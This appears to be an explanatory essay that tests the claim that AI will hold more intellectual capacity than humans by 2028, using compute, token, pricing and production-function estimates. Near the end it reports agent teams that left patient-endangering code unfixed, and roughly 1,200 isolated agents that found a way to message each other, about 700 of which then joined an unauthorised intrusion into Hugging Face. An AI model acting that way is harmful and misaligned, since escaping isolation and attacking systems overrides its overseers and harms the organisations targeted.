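At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. The Core quotes him as opening with "If we are right", but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes the sentence without that condition. According to Outlook Business, he accepted that such projections could be wrong but thought they deserved serious consideration.

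Altman didn't define intellectual capacity, but his wording suggests he meant the capacity threshold. Testing the prediction by counting hours would require knowing how many AI chips exist, what share run models instead of training new ones, how many sessions each chip can serve at once and how much work a session does in an hour. It would also require knowing how many people to count, how long they think and how much they get done.

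The human hours are easier to count. If the 700 million to 1 billion people who do mainly cognitive work each work 40 hours a week, they supply 28 to 40 billion hours. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, so it supplies as many hours as 168/40 = 4.2 full-time workers. Matching the cognitive workforce's hours would therefore take 167 to 238 million agents running nonstop. But Altman spoke of the world's capacity, which could mean everyone's waking hours. Eight billion people who are awake for 16 hours a day have 896 billion waking hours a week, and matching those would take 5.3 billion agents, more than twenty times as many.

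### Converting tokens into workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. The unit is a *worker-equivalent*, the amount of AI running time that matches one full-time worker under a stated conversion. Epoch called its calculation speculative but published the steps, so readers can see where the uncertainty comes from.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day, using both hardware and usage figures. For the hardware estimate, Epoch used press reports to put OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assumed that 44% of them, or 480,000, were doing *inference* (running a finished model). Running well below their top speed, these chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so they could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens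 a day. The usage estimate was 20 trillion tokens a day, based on about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages at 4,000 tokens each, plus 25% more tokens from developers who connect their own software to the model. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch then converted tokens into human working days by assuming that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This calculation treats a token from GPT-5 as worth the same as a token of human thought.

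Epoch's other conversion starts from tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a METR software task that takes a person an hour, which scales to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day amount to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens on these tasks as Epoch's figure for human thought over the same working time. But for translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person.

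The right conversion depends on the task, so Epoch blended the two conversions and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is little more than a rough order of magnitude. It also applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Even 300 million is well short of the cognitive workforce, but OpenAI owned only a small part of the world's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) puts the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents. If all of those chips had run models at the same rate as OpenAI's 480,000, the median of 7 million workers would rise to about 220 million, with at least as much uncertainty.

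Token counts can also mislead when they include text that a model only reads. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In August 2026, agents on the service were using 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people using AI directly. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were stored text that they were rereading, since an agent goes back over its earlier work at each step. Without that text, the agents used at most 1.1 trillion tokens. Some of the 1.4 trillion may be rereading too, so the two totals could be close to equal once all reread text is excluded.

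The same problem weakens one of Epoch's own checks. Epoch found its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day comparable with Google's total of 980 trillion a month, or about 33 trillion a day. But Google reported tokens processed, which may include its models' input as well as their output.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. Epoch assumed that the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.16 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for 116,000 brains, which Epoch rounded to 100,000 workers. Epoch described this as around 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but that estimate, seven million, is only about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure.

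Part of the remaining gap comes from the length of the working day. In the main estimate, Epoch divided 24 hours of AI output by eight hours of human thought, which triples the number of workers. In the brain method, it counted a brain that runs 24 hours a day as one worker. Counting each of those 116,000 brains as three workers would give about 350,000 workers and shrink the gap to a factor of 20.

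| Conversion | What equals one worker | OpenAI's workers, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens a day | about 80 million |
| Tokens used on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch's blend of the two | a mixture | 7 million |
| Brain computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 100,000 |
| Brain computation, three shifts | the same, for eight hours a day | about 350,000 |

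Nobody knows the brain's computing power with any precision. If 10¹³ FLOP per second were enough, the last two rows would be 100 times larger, and both would exceed Epoch's median. More fundamentally, the method gives the same answer whether the chips run an excellent model or a useless one, which makes it the weakest of these conversions for a claim about intellectual capacity.

### Counting agents by the memory they need

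A year later, Epoch started from a different resource, high-bandwidth memory, which is the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Its supply currently limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027 would supply. They then multiplied that figure by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a leading model, such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

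Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, the most capable ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion. The factor of 4.2 converts these figures into full-time workers. (Li and Bye round the frontier range to 140 to 700 million.)

| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers, by hours | Compared with 700 million to 1 billion cognitive workers |
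|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low estimate | 33 million | 139 million | 14% to 20% |
| Frontier, high estimate | 171 million | 718 million | 72% to 103% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 8 to 11 times |

Frontier agents would match the human cognitive workforce only if the highest estimate of agents and the lowest estimate of people were both right. Agents running on the cheaper model would easily exceed it. Neither kind of agent would supply as many hours as eight billion people spend awake. Elliot Stewart, writing in Epoch's newsletter in October 2026, gives the figure of nearly 2 billion as an upper bound that assumes agents run on cheap models. Li and Bye compare agents with the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, a number that even the low frontier estimate exceeds.

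Memory shipped by the end of 2027 could be in use by Altman's date, although Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay its use. Their estimate excludes anything shipped in 2028. If shipments kept growing at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the computing power added in 2028 would exceed the total added in the previous three years.

### How fast capacity is growing

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) reported that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and projected that this number would double roughly every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. It credits the chip count to Epoch AI, but Epoch's published nine-month doubling is for the computing power of the chips sold *each quarter*, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly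 sixfold in 2023. Some of that growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. The world may well have ten times as much AI computing power by the end of 2028, but probably in fewer than 200 million chips.

Raw computing power is also a poor guide to how many agents hardware can run. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The rates differ because an agent in a long session needs a lot of memory. To write each new token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights and the stored record of the session, so memory size and speed often limit how many agents can run. Li's index accounts for this by modelling a session with 262,000 tokens already stored and about 1,000 new ones in each request.

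*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the findings, reports that, on this index, one GB300 provides eight times the capacity of an H200, an older Nvidia chip. It also reports a test with a real model, Kimi K3, in which a GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would be unaffected, but any count of agents based on the index would be double the correct number.

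Epoch expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. The next generation of hardware should also bring a smaller gain, with Nvidia's VR200 providing about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

The largest AI companies have been growing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the 7 million worker-equivalents of October 2025 would have grown to 28 million a year later if OpenAI's models still used as much computing power per task as GPT-5 did.

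### From running hours to finished work

SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes two kinds of benchmark. One measures how many agent sessions a set of chips can serve, how quickly and at what cost. The other measures whether an agent completes its task correctly. Li and Bye's count uses results of the first kind, so it does not depend on whether the agents complete their tasks correctly.

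The number of agents that given hardware can run depends on how fast each has to run. Artificial Analysis tests hardware by replaying real coding sessions and finding the largest number of agents the hardware can run while meeting set speed targets. With looser targets, the same chips would run more agents, but each would get less done in an hour. Two counts of agents are therefore comparable only if they assume similar speeds.

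A rough formula for finished work, in full-time workers, is

W = A × f × 4.2 × v × p

Here *A* is the number of agents that the hardware could run, *f* is the share of the hardware that runs them, *v* is the number of hours of human work that an agent attempts per hour, and *p* is the share of that work that it does acceptably. Suppose the hardware could run 100 million agents but half of it is used for something else, and each agent attempts three hours of human work per hour and does 40% of it acceptably. A plain hour count gives 420 million workers, while the formula gives 252 million. If the agents worked ten times as fast as people, the formula would give 840 million, so an hour count can be too low as well as too high.

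Companies need much of their hardware for training and experiments, which lowers *f*. In Epoch's 2025 estimate, OpenAI used 56% of its chips this way. Li and Bye assumed that all the hardware would run agents when they counted agents, but that only 20% would serve paying customers when they estimated revenue. Applying that 20% to the frontier estimate leaves 28 to 144 million full-time workers. Altman could reply that chips used for training are still capacity, since their owner could switch them to running agents. But the owner would then have to stop developing its next model, which the leading companies have so far been unwilling to do for long.

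*v* and *p* vary with the kind of work. Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times human speed would make *v* very large, but a fast agent that works badly produces little usable work. The best published success rate on whole freelance projects is 41.3%, and on Epoch's own staff tasks no model met the standard for an employee. *p* is zero for any task a model can't do, so any total of worker-equivalents needs a stated set of tasks.

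Quality matters most for the estimate of 8 billion workers, because it assumes that a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, does all the work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best model with openly published weights, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. This is some evidence that cheap models are not far behind, but it covers one field and a different model, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro could do most of what cognitive workers do.

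People also have to give agents instructions and check their results. In the first example, the agents attempt as much work as 630 million people could do. If checking took a tenth of the time people would need to do the work themselves, it would occupy 63 million people full-time, and the net gain would fall from 252 million workers to 189 million. More chips would not remove the need for checking. If companies ran ten times as many agents and each needed as much checking, the checking would occupy 630 million people, close to the entire cognitive workforce.

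Finally, the output of AI labour depends on demand for it. Li and Bye calculate that leading AI companies' revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Selling 20% of the projected capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Customers would therefore have to spend several times more than even that fast growth implies, or prices would have to fall, or many agents would be idle. Idle agents still count in a prediction about capacity, but they add nothing towards the output threshold.

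Demand for AI labour seems to be growing quickly. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Inside OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. But these researchers can use agents without paying from their own budgets, so their usage is weak evidence of how much other employers would buy.

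### What a completed task costs

AI companies charge by the token, but an employer needs to know what a finished task costs. Epoch estimated in 2025 that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, and that GPT-5 could attempt the same task for $1 to $10, using 100,000 to 1 million tokens at $10 per million. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the engineer's pay normally buys a finished job, while GPT-5's attempt may fail.

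Suppose that an attempt costs *a*, that checking the result costs *k* and that the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If the employer keeps trying until an attempt passes the check, it will need 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per completed task = (a + k) / p

If an AI attempt at a task costs $5 and an engineer on $75 an hour spends 12 minutes checking it, each attempt costs $20 in total. At a 50% success rate, each completed task costs $40, which is eight times the price of the AI attempt alone but less than the $75 it would cost for the engineer to do the task in an hour. At a 20% success rate, the cost rises to $100, and the employer would do better without the AI. The break-even success rate is 20/75, or about 27%.

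The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, an agent often fails repeatedly on the same task, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks close to its time horizon. A more cautious employer would let the AI try once and give failed tasks to a person, whose cost is *h*:

cost per completed task = a + k + (1 − p) × h

With a 50% success rate, this comes to $57.50 in the example. The break-even success rate is still 27%, because in both cases the AI is worth using only if a + k is less than p × h.

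Both formulas also assume that the check catches every mistake. Suppose the employer retries until a result passes, but the engineer misses one bad result in ten. Out of 100 attempts, the 50 good results pass, but so do 5 of the 50 bad ones, so about 9% of the accepted work is wrong. If each error costs $1,000 to fix, the average cost per accepted task is $127. An engineer working alone also makes mistakes, and a fair comparison would add their cost to the $75. Even so, an employer might reasonably refuse a $5 attempt at a task where errors are expensive and hard to spot.

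If Li and Bye's revenue figures assume agents that run nonstop, they imply a list price of between $9 and $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of their ranges correspond. The average US white-collar worker, on $7,778 a month, earns about $45 an hour. An hour of agent time may therefore cost about as much as an hour of a person's time, in which case the saving comes from the agent getting more done in that hour.

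### How fast prices are falling

The best evidence on prices comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts this at six times the pace for computing power and 18 times the pace for lithium batteries. The cost calculation includes the number of tokens each model needs, so a low price per token can be offset if a model has to write ten times as many (Xataka, *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*).

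*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do roughly as well for $0.0004 a question, a fall of about 725-fold in under 18 months. This is much faster than the typical fall of 13-fold a year, which would come to about 47-fold over 18 months.

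The rate depends on the benchmark and on how new the level of performance is. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the quarterly figures below. The yearly figures show what each quarterly rate would amount to if it continued for a year.

| What the AI has to achieve | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
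| Game-based puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7- to 9-fold |
| Mathematics problems | 50% to 52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that has just set a record | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 5-fold |

One explanation Emberson and Roodman offer for the fast early fall is that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the drop comes from lower profit margins rather than cheaper computing. They also acknowledge that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so the price of useful work may be falling more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, so the 13-fold average may not apply to a particular job.

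AI bills can rise even as the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, lists three reasons. Customers move to larger models, reasoning models write more tokens before they answer, and an agent may go through 20 to 100 rounds on a single task. An employer who always buys the newest model may therefore see no saving, although last year's work has become much cheaper. The 13-fold figure also does not apply to a task that no model could do last year, because that task had no earlier AI price.

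Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would overstate how much more work AI can supply. Better chips contribute to both figures, so the product would count some of the same improvement twice.

For the employer in the earlier example, a 13-fold fall would cut the price of an attempt from $5 to about $0.38. The cost of a completed task would fall only from $40 to about $31, because the engineer's 12 minutes of checking would still cost $15 per attempt. If an automatic test could check the code for $0.10 instead, a completed task would cost about $1.

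## Combining tasks into total output

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less, because the other parts still take time. If a share *s* of the working time disappears and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report. If AI can do 50% of the work instantly, the report takes five hours, a 2-fold speed-up. At 90% it takes one hour, a 10-fold speed-up, and at 99% the speed-up is 100-fold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of the work.

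AI also takes time to do its share *s* of the work. If it works *k* times as fast as a person, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − s + s/k). An AI that does 90% of the analyst's work at ten times human speed therefore makes the report 5.3 times as fast to produce, rather than the 10 times it would be if the AI's share took no time.

The share has to be measured in working time, because an AI might write 90% of the words in a report while the analyst still spends most of the ten hours collecting the data. Time spent checking the AI's work counts as part of the work left to humans. The engineer in the pricing example needs 12 minutes to check each attempt and so can check at most five an hour, even if the AI is instant and always right.

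Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management expects checking to become the main constraint. GlobeNewswire's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes his model, in which the cost of automation is falling sharply while the cost of human verification hardly falls because people have limited time. His argument is weakest where a machine can do the checking, as with a proof written in Lean.

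EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI takes over all the nonphysical work of research, and output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. If AI's share of the work took no time, the formula implies that physical work takes up half of research time in the fields where output doubles, and about 7% in computer science and statistics.

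### How easily tasks replace each other

The speed-up formula assumes that a job needs its parts in fixed proportions. An economy is more flexible, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (the sum of α(i) × X(i)^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks i)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, X(i) is the amount of task *i* done, and α(i) is that task's weight, where the weights sum to 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily one task can replace another. If one task's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is above one, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, but when σ is below one, every task is essential.

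Suppose an economy has two equally weighted tasks, one done by AI and the other by people. The amount of each task done starts at 1, so total output also starts at 1. The table shows what happens when AI does more of its task while people do the same amount of theirs. AI's share is the share of income its task would earn in a competitive market.

| Amount of AI's task | Output if σ = 1/2 | AI's share | Output if σ = 2 | AI's share |
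|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| No limit | 2 | 0% | No limit | 100% |

If the tasks substitute for each other easily, a 100-fold increase in AI's work raises output 30-fold. If they hardly substitute at all, the same increase doesn't quite double output. In both cases, AI does 99% of the work when measured by the number of completed tasks. Valued at market prices, AI accounts for 91% of output in the first case and 1% in the second. AI could therefore pass the capacity threshold by a wide margin without coming near the output threshold. This is why worker-equivalents, however carefully counted, don't measure output.

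The weights matter too. If software accounts for 2% of an economy's output and σ is 1/2, unlimited free software would raise total output by only about 2%.

Nobody knows the right value of σ for human and AI cognitive work. A study by Young found a value of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and labour, but it used data from older technologies. The value probably also differs between kinds of work. Customers may accept an AI translation in place of a human one, but a hospital can't make up for a missing diagnosis with more translations.

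### Bottleneck tasks

A *bottleneck task* limits total output because the other tasks can't make up for it. Many economists call such tasks weak links. The idea is also called O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The history of computing somewhat supports this idea. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Jones's earlier *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This history is weaker evidence about an AI that can also make that decision.

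*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States, assuming that σ is below one. In its model, if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950 but had still improved at their actual rate, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

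Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Both simulations include a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas allow more automation. Even so, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. One weakness is that they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they call "heroic".

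The main reply to the weak-links argument is that bottlenecks pay well, which attracts effort to them. In the table's example with σ at 1/2, after a 100-fold increase in the output of AI's task, the people doing the bottleneck task earn 99% of all income, and their earnings are almost four times what they were before. Workers who used to do AI's task would therefore want to switch. If they had been half of the workforce and all of them switched, the amount of human work on the bottleneck would double, and total output would rise from 1.98 to 3.9. But real workers would need retraining, which can take years, as it would for a translator becoming a surgeon.

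High pay also gives AI developers a reason to automate the bottleneck itself. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them. Jones and Tonetti's model already includes some of this effect, since firms in it automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply. How soon machines will reach that point is still disputed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier.

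Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to the weight economists give to weak links. But someone can accept that σ is low and still expect very fast growth if AI becomes able to do almost every task within a few years. The capability threshold matters for output because even a few essential tasks that AI can't do limit the value of everything else it does.

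Some bottlenecks lie outside cognitive work, so progress in cognitive work alone would not remove them. A drug trial takes time because researchers must wait to see how patients respond. If AI designed a thousand times as many drugs but hospitals could run only as many trials as before, most of the designs would add little value.

### Why people may keep working

People may still have work after AI becomes better than they are at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would.

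Suppose an hour of AI capacity can produce either 40 translations or 10 contract reviews, while a person can produce 2 translations or 4 reviews in an hour. AI is faster at both. But an hour the person spends on reviews frees 24 minutes of AI capacity, enough for 16 more translations. An hour the person spends translating frees only three minutes, so the person should review contracts.

This works only as long as AI capacity is scarce. If an hour of AI capacity costs $50, the person's hour of reviewing saves $20, so an employer would pay up to $20 for it. If the price falls to $5, the person's hour is worth only $2. Comparative advantage ensures that people can contribute something, but their pay may be too low to live on.

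Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes this reasoning to its limit by assuming that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that total computing grows without bound. He defines bottleneck work as work that must expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and customer support, can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows.

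Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This holds even for work in which people have a comparative advantage, because the number of people is limited. If only people reviewed contracts, the supply of reviews would stay fixed while everything else grew, and at some point it would be worth using AI for reviews as well.

AI may never take over some supplementary work, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. In Fortune's (2026) summary, much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace.

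In Restrepo's model, a person's wage ends up equal to the value of the computing that their work saves, or lower if they do supplementary work that AI does not do. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than before AGI, though he assumes that the amount of computing needed to replace a worker eventually stops falling. Labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero because computing keeps growing and the human workforce does not.

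AI could therefore pass the output threshold, producing more than people do, while almost everyone still has a job. Job losses would not prove that AI had passed it, since people can lose jobs in occupations that account for little of total output.

People may also pay for some services because a human provides them. In a June 2026 conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed an economy in which people sell such services to each other but spend part of their income on machine-made goods. Human baristas would keep some customers, but some income would go to the automated economy. Restrepo doubts that humans would continue to provide many services. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if a far more capable AI that knew them perfectly were always available.

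### How well agents work together

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (DeepMind Institute, 2026), Imas, Koh and Legg argue that economic change depends on how well AI agents coordinate, as well as on the total amount of AI labour. They distinguish *competence*, which is skill at individual tasks, from *coordination*, which is the ability to work with others. They reason that companies compete as organisations, so a test of one agent working alone measures the wrong thing.

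Imas, Koh and Legg's *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) sets out the full model. In its illustrative version, output per worker in a firm with *m* members is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

L is the firm's competence. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term combines what members gain by building on each other's work with what they lose because each has to deal with more colleagues. Its size depends on *c*, the members' average coordination. As long as *c* is below 1, the losses eventually win, and output per worker peaks at a firm size of

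m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Doubling competence doubles output at every firm size but leaves the best size unchanged. Better coordination (higher c) raises the best size. At c = 0.75, the value for most people in the example, the best size is 6. It rises to about 57 at 0.97 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. A small improvement in coordination near c = 1 can therefore change an industry more than a large improvement far below it.

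The model defines competence as a version of the production function with σ = 1/2. For example, a coder might score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. Alone, each has a competence of only 1.8, because a weak skill limits the value of a strong one. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 3 on both skills has a competence of 3, which is higher than either worker's but lower than the firm's. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of mixed human teams *mosaic intelligence*. Copies of one AI model can't gain it by working together because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

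Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a test of 100 people in six subjects. A good result in one subject barely predicted results in the others, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. A company that mixes AI models with different strengths might gain some of the same advantage.

The model includes a market large enough to absorb any amount of output and a small niche market. It gives four cases, depending on which abilities AI has.

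| Case | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average | Below the threshold | All 14 people keep their jobs, but wages fall |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every human | At or below the threshold | AI firms stay small, and human coordinators earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best humans at everything | Above the threshold | One giant AI firm serves the large market, and some human coordinators lose their jobs |
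| ASI | Above every human | Above the threshold and every human | One giant AI firm serves the large market, and people keep only specialist jobs in the niche market |

In the minimal AGI case, specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 units, although nobody loses a job. Imas concludes that AI's impact will probably show up in wages before employment. The model shows that coordination could matter this much, but it is not a forecast and does not assess today's systems. Imas and colleagues also describe its formula for firm size as somewhat ad hoc.

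#### Evidence on teams of agents

There are good reasons to expect that AI agents will eventually coordinate better than people. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that people communicate slowly and may avoid work when nobody is watching. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. An agent can also give a copy of itself all its notes and files, whereas a person has to write a summary.

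Current agents fall well short of this. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that the output of a team of agents grows in proportion to the team's size raised to a power of 0.48 to 0.68. At that rate, ten times as many agents produce only 3 to 5 times as much. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. They also apply only to agents working together on a problem. A million agents answering separate customer enquiries don't need to coordinate, so their output adds up.

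OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent AI breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods. OpenAI has also found that agents trained in groups easily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager directed eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One assignment was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did, and the gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most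 capable model tested.

The main reason was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it endangered patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification.

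Programs that missed more patients also cost less to run, so these teams chose a different balance between safety and cost rather than simply producing less. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about productivity. It does support the claim that more competent models don't always coordinate better, because better models didn't consistently have smaller gaps. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on a task about recommending news articles.

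*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured group results more directly. It gave several users a shared resource and compared one agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per user. In one setting, the users were researchers sharing an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

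Each agent in these teams served its own user, so the agents were more like customers competing for a service than staff with a common employer. In a clinic where urgent patients needed appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Instructing the teams to book patients the same day and act on everything they heard raised their success rate to 95.3%, so much of their shortfall evidently came from unclear priorities.

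AI agents can get less done as a group when they are identical. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs per group. Groups running on the model Sol completed 6.00 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its instructions, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. With different numbers, otherwise identical agents had a reason to make different choices.

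Market-like rules may also help. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system from Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually develop specialised roles.

The experiments support Imas and colleagues' view of how well AI agents coordinate today. They give less support to treating coordination as a fixed property of a model, since the same models did much better under different rules. Companies might improve coordination quickly by reorganising their agents, without waiting for a new model. But the teams in these experiments had between four and 52 agents, and nobody knows whether the same changes would work for thousands.

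Agents can also coordinate well on work they were not assigned. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test, meant to be isolated from each other, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies are the best place to look for large effects on output, because their staff have the newest models and know how to use them. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

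Neither figure measures how much faster Anthropic makes progress. The speed-up formula would turn 90% into a 10-fold gain only if writing code took all of the company's working time and directing and reviewing Claude took none. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful code. As a rough comparison, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about twice as fast as usual in the autumn of 2026, rather than 45 times as fast.

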